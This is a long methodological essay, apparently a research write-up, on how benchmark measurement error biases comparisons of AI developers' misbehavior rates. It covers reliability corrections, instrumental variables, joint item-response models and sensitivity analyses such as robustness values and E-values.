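Standard errors are the easiest source for the amount of error, but the usual binomial standard error includes error that all models share. In a panel with about 60% accuracy on GPQA Diamond and a within-group standard deviation of 4 points in true scores, the true variance is 16 and the full binomial variance is 12. If the models share half of that error, the observed variance is about 22. Subtracting 12 leaves 10 instead of 16, which makes the corrected slope 60% too steep. Without any correction, the slope would have been 27% too shallow.

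An analyst with question-level results can avoid this. For each pair of models in the same group, the analyst computes the error variance of the difference between their scores on the same questions. The shared error cancels in each difference, and half the average of these variances is the error variance to subtract.

Splitting the test in half also removes shared error. The analyst divides the questions at random, scores every model on both halves, and calculates the correlation r between the halves among models of the same group. Each half is shorter than the full test and so less reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula adjusts for that:

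λ = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.47 between halves gives the reliability of 0.64 in the example. But with only 20 models, one such split gives a 95% interval for the reliability of roughly 0.05 to 0.85, which is too wide to use. The pairwise error variance is much more precise because it is based on hundreds of questions, not just 20 models.

Repeated runs do not capture error from the choice of questions, so a correction based on them is too small. Split halves capture that error but miss error from the prompt format, software and subject matter, which both halves share. Culpepper and Aguinis similarly point out that Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic for the consistency of a test's questions, reflects only one of several sources of error.

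Correcting with a well-estimated reliability can also give a wrong result if the error is of a different kind. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, simulated 100,000 users of a language model whose quality differed by type of task. How much users benefited depended on their usual tasks, which Tribbia estimated from past use. Those estimates correlated 0.861 from one period to another. The true effect of quality on active days was 1.0, the regression gave 0.876, and dividing by 0.861 gave 1.017. For session length, however, the true effect was 0.400 and the regression gave 0.396, so the same division made the estimate worse, raising it to 0.459.

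Tribbia attributes this to Berkson error, in which the true values scatter around the measured ones rather than the reverse. Berkson error doesn't dilute the slope of a straight line, so the session lengths needed no correction. If this is right, the good result for active days was partly luck, because the shortfall there came from the curved model and happened to be about the right size.

Capability scores can also contain Berkson error. If an index has already replaced noisy scores with expected capabilities, as regression calibration does, correcting again by the reliability would overshoot. An analyst therefore needs to know how the index was computed before applying any of these formulas.

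### What the correction costs in a small panel

The correction can reduce false findings, but dividing the slope by a number below 1 also enlarges its chance error. In the hardest simulation by Counsell and Cribbie, with 50 cases, a reliability of 0.5 and groups that differed strongly in ability, ordinary regression reported a nonexistent effect 50% of the time. The correction reduced that to 4.5%. But even when the correction used the right reliability, its estimates were off by 20% to 45% of the true effect on average, compared with at most 9% at a reliability of 0.8.

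They recommend subtracting each person's earlier score from the later one instead, which had less bias and detected more real effects. That works for two rounds of the same test, but it has no equivalent here because a misbehavior rate minus a GPQA score is not a meaningful quantity.

The next table shows the drawback of the correction for the two-developer example, with equally many models from each developer and unexplained variation of 10 points in misbehavior. The calculations treat the error variance as known exactly and use formulas that are accurate only for large samples. The last two columns give the square root of the average squared distance between the estimated gap and the true gap, which reflects both bias and chance.

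| Number of models | 95% interval, uncorrected | 95% interval, corrected | Total error, uncorrected | Total error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±14 | ±19 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| 40 | ±9 | ±13 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

Correcting the regression reduces precision about as much as dropping half the models from the panel. With 20 models, the uncorrected estimate is closer to the truth on average, despite its bias of 5.5 points, but with 40 the corrected estimate is closer. An analyst with 20 models may still prefer the correction, because uncorrected intervals are centered on the wrong value, which can mislead readers in the same direction across many similar studies.

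In small panels the corrected estimate is also less stable than the formulas imply. The denominator is an estimated variance minus the error variance, and with 20 models the estimated variance is imprecise. In about one in six panels of that size, the denominator would be less than half its true value by chance. It can also be negative, as it would be for the top three models on Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond list, and the corrected slope then has the wrong sign.

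Standard errors from ordinary regression software don't reflect any of this. In the patent study, the standard error for the measure with the larger discrepancy was 0.8 before the correction and 2.2 after it. *A Framework for Using Value-Added in Regressions* (2021) reached the same conclusion with data from 19,351 classrooms in North Carolina, where the proper adjustment increased standard errors by more, on average, than allowing for classrooms that share a teacher. A bootstrap can include the missing uncertainty. The analyst draws models from the panel at random, with replacement, and repeats the whole procedure for each draw, including the estimate of the error. Tribbia did this with users, so the interval for the corrected effect also reflected uncertainty about the reliability.

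A less noisy score avoids much of this problem. In the example, averaging the score with one from a second, equally good benchmark with independent errors would halve the error variance, and ordinary regression on the average would leave a false gap of 3.3 points. With 20 models, the regression's total error would be about 7.6 points, lower than either figure in the first row of the table.

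## Do several benchmarks together measure capability well enough?

Averaging several benchmarks removes error that reruns of one benchmark leave in, because each benchmark has its own questions, format and subject. The Spearman-Brown formula, used above for two halves of one test, also gives the reliability of an average of k benchmarks from r, the mean correlation between them:

λ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

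The 12 capability benchmarks that Ren and colleagues combined correlate at 0.675 on average. A single benchmark has a reliability of 0.68 as a measure of what the 12 have in common. Averaging two benchmarks raises the reliability to 0.81, and averaging all 12 raises it to 0.96.

Error here includes more than the random error counted in the earlier calculations, which gave GPQA Diamond a reliability of about 0.95 among eight leading models. If a model is unusually good at science questions for its general ability, its GPQA score overstates that ability. When reliability is estimated from the correlation between benchmarks, this overstatement also counts as error, so the estimated reliability of a single benchmark is much lower.

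The next table applies the formula to the two-developer example, where the true gap is zero and the raw gap is 15 points.

| Benchmarks averaged | Reliability across the panel | Within-group reliability | False gap after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.3 |

With twelve benchmarks, less than a tenth of the capability effect remains. But Ren and colleagues' panel runs from very small chat models to large ones. If an analyst keeps only similar models and the standard deviation of true capability halves, the true variance falls to a quarter while the error variance stays the same, so the mean correlation drops to 0.34. In that narrower panel, reliability is 0.86 with twelve benchmarks and 0.51 with two.

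Kearns found a milder drop of this kind in real data. Across 4,395 models, scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, had a mean rank correlation of 0.64. After he removed the part of each score that a model's size predicts, the correlation fell to 0.48. Two such tasks together would have a reliability of 0.78 across the whole panel, but 0.65 among models of the same size.

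All these figures assume that a model's errors on different benchmarks are independent. If one developer's models do well on every multiple-choice test because they handle the format well, the benchmarks correlate more strongly, and the formula counts the extra correlation as capability. If shared error accounts for 0.10 of the 0.675 correlation, the reliability of the twelve-benchmark average is 0.82 instead of 0.96, and adding more benchmarks with the same shared error cannot raise it above 0.85.

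### Estimated ability is still a noisy score

Ren and colleagues used a principal component, which can give benchmarks different weights, unlike a plain average. Kearns points out that principal component analysis implicitly treats every benchmark as free of measurement error, so quirks of individual benchmarks end up in the capability scores. When the benchmarks all correlate about equally with one another, the component weights them nearly equally and is hardly more reliable than an average.

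Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, works with single questions. Its common two-parameter version adds a discrimination parameter, a, to the logistic curve used earlier for benchmark ceilings:

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

Here d is the question's difficulty, and a larger value of a means the question separates stronger models from weaker ones more sharply. If the curve fits, the method can compare models that answered different questions.

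The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks and estimates their relative difficulty using models tested on more than one of them. A model gets a higher index value for doing well on harder benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI also fits a logistic curve that converts an index value into an expected score. The curve flattens near the benchmark's maximum score, so the index can account for ceiling effects, unlike an average of raw scores.

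The index still depends on how informative the underlying scores are. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* estimates this with a toy model, which divides each benchmark's typical deviation from its curve by the slope of the curve. In this model, a score of 50% on the private part of FrontierMath's hardest tier determines a model's index value to within 0.75 points, compared with 4 points for a score of 95%. The post cautions against taking the exact curves seriously.

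Adding a benchmark can make a composite worse. Suppose one benchmark measures a model's capability with a standard error of 0.75 index points and a nearly saturated one measures it with a standard error of 4. If their errors are independent, a plain average of the two estimates has a standard error of 2.0, much higher than the better benchmark has alone. Weighting each estimate by its precision lowers this to 0.74, barely better than 0.75. Standardizing scores within a panel of frontier models has the same drawback as the plain average, because it magnifies the tiny, mostly random differences on a saturated benchmark until they count as much as differences on the other benchmarks.

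An index built from incomplete results can also bias comparisons between developers. If most of one developer's models were tested on benchmarks whose difficulty the index overestimates, all of those models get values that are too high. Like contamination, this error affects the models as a group, so testing more of the developer's models on the same benchmarks will not remove it.

Even without such errors, a better estimate of capability is still imprecise. In *Measurement Induced Confounding*, Perrett and Kanopka (2026) simulated a study of whether college raises income when more motivated people are more likely to attend and also earn more. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time with 1,000 people who answered 100 yes-or-no questions about their motivation. The bias in the estimated effect of college was 0.050 standard deviations when they controlled for the total score, 0.058 when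 they controlled for ability estimates from the two-parameter model, and 0.048 when they controlled for all 100 answers separately.

These biases are small in absolute terms but are more than a third of the true effect, which was about 0.14 on the same scale. In the simulation, college-goers are about 1.1 units more motivated than the others, and 100 such questions have a within-group reliability of roughly 0.92. For those values, the leak formula gives a bias of about 0.06, close to the simulated biases. Weighting people by their estimated chance of attending college, another standard method, produced larger biases of 0.10 to 0.13.

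An analyst may try to account for uncertainty in the capability scores by drawing random values from each model's uncertainty interval, running the regression on each set of draws and averaging the results. Political scientists widely use this procedure, which they call the "method of composition." Jerzak and Jessee showed that it usually increases the bias, because each draw adds noise to a score that is already noisy. If the draws double the error variance, the average false gap rises from 5.5 to 8.0 points, as in the SIMEX example.

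Jerzak and Jessee's survey example shows how much the choice of method can change the result. They estimated how strongly political knowledge, measured with four questions, predicts whether people consider voting a duty. Ordinary regression gave a slope of 0.42 among 3,059 respondents, the method of composition gave 0.20, and estimating knowledge and its slope in a single model gave 0.67.

### Estimating capability and the gap together

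A joint model never settles on one capability score per model. It estimates the capabilities, the slope and the gap at the same time, so the uncertainty about capability carries through to the final answer. Perrett and Kanopka's version works as follows when applied to a comparison of two developers:

1. Write down how capability produces benchmark answers, using the two-parameter curve for each question.
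2. Write down how capability relates to the group. The probability that a model belongs to developer B rises or falls with C along a logistic curve.
3. Write down how capability and group produce misbehavior: Y = constant + γG + βC + noise.
4. Give C a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which fixes its units, and give every other unknown a wide range of plausible starting values.
5. Have a computer draw thousands of complete sets of values for the unknowns. Each set contains a capability for every model, two parameters for every question, a slope and a gap. Sets that fit all the data well come up more often.
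6. Average the values of γ across the draws to get the estimated gap, and take the middle 95% of them as its interval.

The second step relates capability to the developer, so that the joint model pulls each uncertain capability estimate toward the mean for the right developer. Without this step, the joint model would pull each estimate toward the mean of the whole panel, which leaves the false gap in place, as regression calibration does. The step is easy to leave out because nobody is trying to predict which developer made a model.

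In the simulation, joint estimation had no detectable bias. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time and were no wider than those of the other methods, which contained it less than 95% of the time. The test favored joint estimation, however, because Perrett and Kanopka generated the data from nearly the same equations that the joint model uses.

They also tried the method on real data from a study by Keller and colleagues, which was designed to have a known answer. Participants said whether they would prefer training in mathematics or in vocabulary, and then received one at random. The randomized results show how much the mathematics training raised scores on a later test. Keller and colleagues then created a second dataset by keeping only the people who got the training they preferred, so that it looks as if everyone had chosen for themselves. An analyst of that dataset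 has to adjust for earlier mathematical ability, which was measured by a pretest of just 12 questions.

| Method | Estimated effect of the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | 0.76 |
| Joint estimation | 0.73 |
| Regression on the total pretest score | 1.24 |
| Regression on estimated ability | 1.24 |
| Regression on the 12 separate answers | 1.19 |
| Weighting, three versions | 0.99 to 1.19 |

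All the methods also adjusted for nine other characteristics, such as age, education and whether people liked mathematics. The six conventional estimates were all too high, as we would expect if people better at mathematics tended to choose the mathematics training. The randomized result has random error, so the match to within 0.03 is partly luck. But the conventional regressions missed the experimental result by about 0.45, and their 95% intervals did not include it.

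Comparisons of language models have far less data. The two-parameter curve needs 396 question parameters on GPQA Diamond. A panel of 20 models gives only 20 answers to each question, too few to tell how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. An analyst could estimate these parameters from a public leaderboard with thousands of models and hold them fixed, provided the questions work the same way for both sets of models. The slope and the gap would still depend on 20 misbehavior rates, so their estimates would be about as imprecise as those from the other corrections in small panels.

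Joint estimation also depends on choosing equations of the right form. Perrett and Kanopka call this a substantial limitation, because the flexible machine-learning methods usually used for curved relationships cannot yet be used in models with an unobserved confounder. When misbehavior rates are near 0% or 100%, an analyst can at least replace the straight line in step 3 with a logistic curve for the number of test cases in which a model misbehaves.

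The joint model also assumes that developers affect their models' benchmark answers only through capability, and this assumption is harder to fix. If one developer's models were trained on the benchmark questions, their extra correct answers raise their estimated capability, and the adjusted gap is as wrong as it would be in a simpler regression.

### One benchmark as an instrument for another

A much simpler method needs only two benchmark scores per model. Write the scores as W₁ = C + U₁ and W₂ = C + U₂. If the two errors are independent of each other, the scores vary together only because of true capability, so their covariance equals the variance of C. The analyst can then estimate the slope without knowing either benchmark's reliability:

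slope = covariance of W₂ and Y / covariance of W₂ and W₁

where both covariances are within groups. Statisticians call W₂ an instrument for W₁. In the two-developer example, the covariances are 4.375 and 0.4375, so the slope is 10 and the false gap disappears.

The two benchmarks don't have to use the same scale, because the units of W₂ cancel. Jerzak and Jessee warn that using an instrument exaggerates the slope when the capability score is standardized. In their survey example, the slope was 1.14 with an instrument and 0.67 with joint estimation. But they show that the coefficients on accurately measured variables, such as the developer, are still correct in large samples, because standardizing also shrinks the capability gap between developers.

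Either benchmark can be the instrument, and the two choices give somewhat different answers. *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) introduced a method for using both, called obviously related instrumental variables. The analyst puts the scores on a common scale and enters every model in the dataset twice. W₂ is the instrument for W₁ in one copy, and the roles are reversed in the other. A single regression on both copies then estimates one slope and one gap. The standard errors must account for the dependence between each model's two rows.

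Gillen and colleagues replicated three classic experiments with data from repeated surveys of Caltech students, and the results changed substantially once they dealt with measurement error. One of their questions resembles the comparison of developers. Men choose to compete more often than women in many experiments, and researchers had controlled for risk attitudes and overconfidence to see whether a gap remained. Gender, like a developer's name, is recorded almost without error, while the controls are noisy. According to Healy's lecture slides, *Instrumental Variable (IV) to deal with Measurement Error (ME)*, the better-measured controls accounted for the gap.

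This again lowers precision. The next table shows the total error for the two-developer example with two equally good benchmarks, calculated with large-sample formulas.

| Number of models | Ordinary regression on the average of both | One benchmark as instrument | Instruments in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| 40 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

With 20 models, averaging the two benchmarks is more accurate than using instruments in both directions, even though some bias remains. The two methods are equally accurate at about 40 models, and instruments are clearly better at 100. Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, also compare ordinary regression with instruments for a noisy control variable and conclude that ignoring the error is sometimes acceptable. They note that instruments give biased estimates too, although that bias vanishes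 as the sample grows.

Instruments become unreliable when the two benchmarks are only weakly correlated within groups, because the slope's denominator is then close to zero. Jerzak and Jessee recommend checking the F-statistic for how well one score predicts the other, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. In the example with 20 models, the within-group correlation between the benchmarks is 0.64 and the F-statistic is about 12. If the correlation were 0.3, the F-statistic would be about 2.

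Close agreement can also mean that two measures share their errors. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) used language models' ratings of how much AI could help with thousands of work tasks to study how that relates to wages. Ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a slope of 0.080, and using Claude Sonnet 4's ratings as an instrument raised it to 0.100. On 114 tasks that three models rated, the two Claude models' ratings correlated at 0.77. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini correlated at only 0.41 with Haiku's and 0.31 with Sonnet's.

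The figures may contradict Espinal Maya's conclusion that models from the same family make better instruments. If all three models made independent errors, their correlations would determine the reliability of each one. Haiku's would be 0.77 × 0.41 / 0.31, or 1.02, above the maximum of 1. With 114 tasks this could be chance, but errors shared by the two Claude models would produce the same result. If they do share errors, the correction from 0.080 to 0.100 is too small.

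The same applies to benchmarks. Suppose the two benchmarks in the two-developer example have errors with a covariance of 0.1, perhaps because both are multiple-choice tests. The estimated slope is then 8.1 instead of 10, and a false gap of 2.8 points remains, compared with 4.3 under ordinary regression on the average. An analyst should therefore pair benchmarks that differ in subject, format and grading, such as a science exam and a programming test, even if another pair gives more similar results.

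Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is another possible instrument. Ren and colleagues correlated it with safety benchmarks as a check on their capabilities score. Leaked test answers don't affect training compute, but it is a valid instrument only if it influences misbehavior solely through capability, and many developers don't publish it.

### How independent are benchmark errors?

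In the largest test of this assumption, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard used six benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, difficult mathematics problems, IFEval (following precise instructions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). They compared six theories of how answers to different questions are related. They preferred a bifactor model, which explains each answer by a general ability that affects all questions and an ability specific to that question's benchmark.

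If these separate abilities are unrelated, averaging benchmarks improves reliability as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Hardy and colleagues found a strong general ability. But under every theory, some pairs of questions, including pairs from different benchmarks, stayed correlated after the statistical model accounted for the abilities. All six theories also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related. Something other than the modeled abilities makes benchmark scores correlate, so 0.96 is probably too high for the reliability of a twelve-benchmark average.

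Hardy and colleagues also divided the variance in leaderboard scores among its sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, which is harmless because they affect all models alike. The contributor, roughly whoever submitted the model, accounted for about 9% of the total variance, or 15% of the variance not due to difficulty. That was more than architecture (4%) or type of tuning (2%). Another 4% came from contributors whose models did better on some benchmarks than on others.

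Averaging reduces the 4%, because strengths on different benchmarks partly cancel. It doesn't reduce the 9%, which appears on all benchmarks together. Hardy and colleagues stress that this part isn't random noise, since contributors differ in their data, computing power and methods. Some contributors' models may really be more capable, while others may score higher because they were trained on similar questions, and the scores look the same either way. Subtracting each contributor's average would remove the inflation, but also the true capability gap Δ that the adjustment is supposed to account for.

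*AI Cartography* also reports a reliability of 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general ability, but these figures describe how consistent the slope of performance on model size is across settings. Each is the squared average slope divided by the sum of that square and the variance of the slope between settings. At 0.53, the slope's standard deviation between settings is nearly as large as its average. At 0.97, a given increase in model size goes with about the same gain in capability in every setting. Hardy and colleagues add that the two figures are not directly interchangeable. Neither is the share of score variance that comes from true capability, so it would be a mistake to use 0.97 as λ in an errors-in-variables correction.

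The comparison of rankings is more useful for choosing a control variable. Rankings by leaderboard score and by estimated general ability had a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by general ability. Comparisons of frontier developers also use models from the top of the range, though the leaderboard contained only open models, many of them variants of the same few originals.

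The choice of benchmarks can matter as much as their number. In the same study, models with a chat template, which usually indicates instruction tuning, had slightly lower general ability (−0.22), much higher ability specific to IFEval (+1.82), and lower ability specific to MuSR (−1.03). If one developer tunes its models more heavily to follow instructions, a composite that includes IFEval but not MuSR will overstate those models' general capability.

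Kearns questions whether there is a single general ability. He suspected that the dominant factor in earlier studies mostly reflected model size. His structured capabilities model therefore makes several abilities depend on size and gives each task its own error. It also converts scores with a logistic curve that allows for guessing. In an ordinary factor model, one factor explained 72% of the variance the 19 tasks share, while in the structured model the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

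The logistic conversion probably accounts for most of the improvement, although Kearns attributes the improvement to separating size from ability. A version with the conversion and no size term gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. His model's average error in predicting scores on an unseen task was 1.16, against 1.47 for principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant. The factors can correlate with one another, so the result doesn't rule out a general ability. But if there are several abilities and misbehavior depends mainly on one, adjusting for a single composite leaves part of that ability's effect in the comparison, however many benchmarks the composite contains.

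*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, looks more directly at how capability and safety benchmarks overlap. It applied a version of item response theory that models several abilities at once to 100 open models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was for, and it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety.

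MMLU-Pro scores correlated at 0.97 with general reasoning, GPQA scores at 0.81 and MuSR scores at 0.67. Squaring a benchmark's correlation with an ability gives its reliability as a measure of that ability, so these correlations imply reliabilities of about 0.94, 0.66 and 0.45. These estimates are somewhat too high because each benchmark helped define the general reasoning dimension. All the models came out by March 2025, and the figures may differ for newer ones.

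Models toward the safe end of the safety dimension also scored significantly higher on MATH and IFEval, with correlations of about 0.4 and 0.3. The correlations for MMLU-Pro and GPQA were weaker and not significant. Training a model to follow instructions may also teach it to refuse harmful requests. If so, its IFEval score partly reflects the behavior that a misbehavior test measures, and controlling for that score would remove part of a real difference in disposition. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are therefore better controls than a larger composite that includes IFEval when comparing how often models comply with harmful requests.

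## How can one test whether leftover confounding explains a result?

An analyst who can't settle on one reliability figure can calculate how much measurement error would make the adjusted gap disappear. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis, and it gives a range of corrected estimates, each based on a stated assumption about the error. Researchers seldom do one. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, found 64 papers from 2017 in three leading political science journals that made a causal argument without a randomized experiment, and only four of them included a formal sensitivity analysis.

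### One formula with two unknowns

Dividing b by the within-group reliability λ corrects for random error, and subtracting δ from the observed score gap corrects for inflated scores. Together these give

corrected gap = raw gap − (b/λ) × (observed score gap − δ)

The raw gap, the slope b and the observed score gap come from the data, but the analyst has to supply λ and δ. A positive δ means that the scores of the group coded as 1 are too high relative to the other group's, and a negative δ means that they are too low.

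Suppose a regression gives an adjusted gap of 8 points, with the same slope (b = 6.36) and score gap (1.5 units in favor of group 1) as in the two-developer example. The adjustment removed 6.36 × 1.5, or about 9.5 points, so the raw gap was 17.5 points. The table gives the corrected gap under a range of assumptions.

| Within-group reliability λ | δ = −0.3 | δ = 0 | δ = +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
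| 0.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | −1.5 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | −5.4 | −1.5 | 2.3 |

The ordinary regression assumes a reliability of 1 and no inflation. If the reliability is actually 0.8 and the inflation is 0.3, the two errors cancel and the regression happens to give the right answer. With no inflation, lowering the reliability from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the gap by 1.7 points. Inflating the less capable group's scores by about 0.2 units would reduce the gap by the same amount. At 11.5 points per unit, that is only two or three points on GPQA Diamond.

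Before filling in such a table, the analyst should check how the groups were formed. If models were grouped by their benchmark scores, the ordinary regression needs no correction and λ should stay at 1. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) gives a medical parallel: doctors decide whether to start a patient on an HIV drug based on the measured count of immune cells rather than the true count.

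### The reliability at which the gap disappears

With δ = 0, setting the corrected gap to zero and solving for λ gives the tipping-point reliability:

λ* = b × score gap / (b × score gap + adjusted gap)

In the example, λ* is 9.54/(9.54 + 8), or about 0.54. The denominator is the raw gap, so λ* is the share of the raw gap that the adjustment removed. Readers can therefore calculate it from a paper's raw and adjusted gaps, provided that both come from the same panel and the regression included the group label. If the adjustment removed a tenth of the gap, reliability would have to be as low as 0.1 for random error to explain the rest.

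The formula works only if the adjustment made the gap smaller. With a slope of −6.36 and the same adjusted gap of 8 points, it gives a reliability of 6.2, which is impossible because reliability can't exceed 1. Here the adjustment raised the gap from −1.5 to 8, and correcting for random error would raise it further. Random error therefore can't explain the gap, though inflation still could.

To judge whether a reliability of 0.54 is plausible, one can convert it to an amount of error. The scores have a variance of 0.6875 within groups, so a reliability of 0.54 means an error variance of 0.31 and a typical error of 0.56 units. On GPQA Diamond that would be about 6.4 points. The chance selection of questions can't produce that much error, because the binomial standard error at 60% accuracy is only 3.5 points.

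But subject-specific strengths count as error too, and the correlations among Ren and colleagues' benchmarks imply a within-group reliability of 0.48 for a single benchmark. If the control variable was one such benchmark, leftover differences in capability can explain the whole 8-point gap. If it was an average of two, with a reliability of 0.65, 2.9 points remain. If it was an average of twelve, with a reliability of 0.92, about 7 points remain.

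In the example, λ* = 0.54 should be compared with the within-group reliability of 0.64, not the pooled reliability of 0.80. An error variance only a quarter larger would reach the tipping point.

Inflated scores change the tipping point, which is the reliability at which the gap disappears. It is 0.65 if the less capable group's scores are 0.3 units too high, and 0.44 if the more capable group's scores are too high by the same amount.

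As reliability falls, the corrected gap loses statistical significance well before it reaches zero. With 100 models and unexplained variation of 10 points in misbehavior, the adjusted gap of 8 points has a 95% interval of about 2 to 14. Once the analyst corrects for measurement error, the interval includes zero at any reliability below about 0.84.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend this kind of search and tried it on two personality questionnaires that 604 people had filled in. They tested whether each questionnaire helps predict illegal drug use after accounting for the other. For agreeableness, both contributions were statistically significant only if the questionnaires' reliabilities were at least 0.92. The measured reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79, so the apparent finding was probably an artifact of measurement error. For neuroticism, a reliability of 0.5 was enough, which is easy to believe.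 For a third trait, honesty-humility, the required reliability was 0.78 and the measured values averaged 0.74, so Westfall and Yarkoni call the evidence weak at best.

### What the data rule out on their own

The squared correlation that limits reliability across the whole panel has a counterpart within groups. Let r be the partial correlation between the benchmark score and the misbehavior rate given the group, which is their correlation within groups. Under classical error, their covariance is β times the variance of C, so

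r² = (β × variance of C)² / (variance of W × variance of Y)

The variance of Y is β² times the variance of C, plus noise, so it is at least β² times the variance of C. Putting that smaller quantity in the denominator can only make the fraction larger, and it then simplifies to the variance of C divided by the variance of W. Therefore

r² ≤ λ

If a benchmark score predicts misbehavior well, it can't consist mostly of noise. When Westfall and Yarkoni assumed reliabilities that were too low, their software failed or returned impossible correlations.

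In the example r is 0.44, so the reliability is at least 0.19. This lower limit is far below the tipping point of 0.54, so the data alone cannot rule out random error as the whole explanation. They could do so only if r were above 0.74. Removing variance that capability cannot have caused raises the limit a little. If each misbehavior rate comes from 100 test cases and is near 50%, chance in those cases accounts for 25 of the 144 units of variance in Y, and the limit rises to 0.23. A second benchmark helps more. If its errors are independent of the first benchmark's and the two benchmarks correlate at 0.64 within groups, the limit is about 0.4. All these limits are estimates, and with 20 models they are rough.

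An older result gives the same limit. The analyst can regress misbehavior on the score, or regress the score on misbehavior and take the reciprocal of the slope. The first slope is too shallow because of the error in the score. The second is too steep because it treats all other variation in misbehavior as if it were error too. The true slope lies between them. Erickson, in *Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation*, traces this result to Gini in 1921. The second slope equals b/r², the corrected slope at the lowest reliability the data allow.

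In the example, the direct slope is 6.4 points per unit and the reverse slope is 32.9. The true adjusted gap therefore lies between 8 and −32 points. This range is too wide to reveal much about the two developers, but calculating it requires no estimate of reliability. If both ends had been positive, no amount of classical error could have explained the gap.

*Consistent Sets of Estimates for Regressions with Errors in All Variables* (Klepper and Leamer, 1984) extended the bounds to regressions in which every variable contains error. This matters when the property under comparison is also uncertain, for example when outsiders estimate how much reasoning training each model received. The analyst runs one regression with each variable as the outcome, then solves each for the original coefficients. If every coefficient keeps its sign across all the regressions, the true values lie within the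 region that the results span. If any sign changes, the data alone do not bound the coefficients. The gap in the example changes sign, so an uncertain group variable would leave it unbounded. The paper shows that assuming a limit on how large the errors are can restore the bounds.

All these bounds require uncorrelated errors. When cheating raises both the benchmark score and the misbehavior rate, it inflates r, and the lower limit on reliability can exceed the true reliability.

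### Measures of an unknown confounder's strength

A different approach treats leftover capability as a variable that the regression left out, and asks how strong such a variable would have to be. Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value answers this with a single number. It is the share of the remaining variance that a confounder would need to explain, both in the group label and in the outcome, to bring the estimated gap to zero. "Remaining" means what the variables already in the regression leave unexplained. The calculation needs only the t-value of the gap (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom:

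f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom)

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

In a survey from Darfur, people injured in attacks on their villages held more favorable attitudes toward peace. Cinelli and Hazlett calculate a robustness value of about 14% for this result. They argue that gender predicted who was attacked within a village better than anything else did. A confounder as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the remaining variance in attitudes and 1% in who was injured, which is too little to remove the result.

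For the adjusted gap of 8 points with 100 models, t is about 2.8 and the robustness value is 24%. If the true reliability is 0.64 and the true slope is 10, leftover capability explains 20% of the remaining variance in the group label and 14% of the remaining variance in misbehavior. Both figures are below 24%, so one can correctly conclude from the robustness value that leftover capability cannot account for the entire gap. It still accounts for 5.5 of the 8 points, which a reader could easily miss after seeing that the result "passes". Cinelli and Hazlett's formula also works for partial reductions, and here it is more useful to calculate how much confounding would remove half the gap.

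Comparing the unknown confounder with a measured one is harder in this setting than in the Darfur study. The obvious measured confounder to use is the benchmark score, but one can assume that the part of capability it does not capture matters less than the score only if within-group reliability is above 0.5. Below that, the leftover part explains more of the variation in misbehavior than the score does.

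Simple comparisons with measured variables can mislead even without measurement error. In a simulation by Cinelli and Hazlett, a hidden confounder as strong as a measured one produced the entire estimated effect of 0.5. The informal comparison suggested that 0.31 would remain after adjustment, while their formal bound gave the correct answer of zero. *confoundvis* (2026), a software package for such analyses, includes an informal comparison for a heart procedure and deaths within 30 days. A hidden factor would have needed an odds ratio of 3.39 to explain the result, while the measured variables had odds ratios from about 0.7 to 1.4. If those variables contain error, their true odds ratios may well be further from 1, which would make the comparison less reassuring.

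Epidemiologists more often use the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. It also gives the minimum strength that a confounder needs, but expresses it as a risk ratio, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a difference between two percentages, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends using the ratio of the two adjusted risks. Adjusted misbehavior rates of 28% and 20% have a ratio of 1.4 and an E-value of 2.1, which means that a confounder would need a risk ratio of at least 2.1 with both the group and misbehavior to explain the whole gap.

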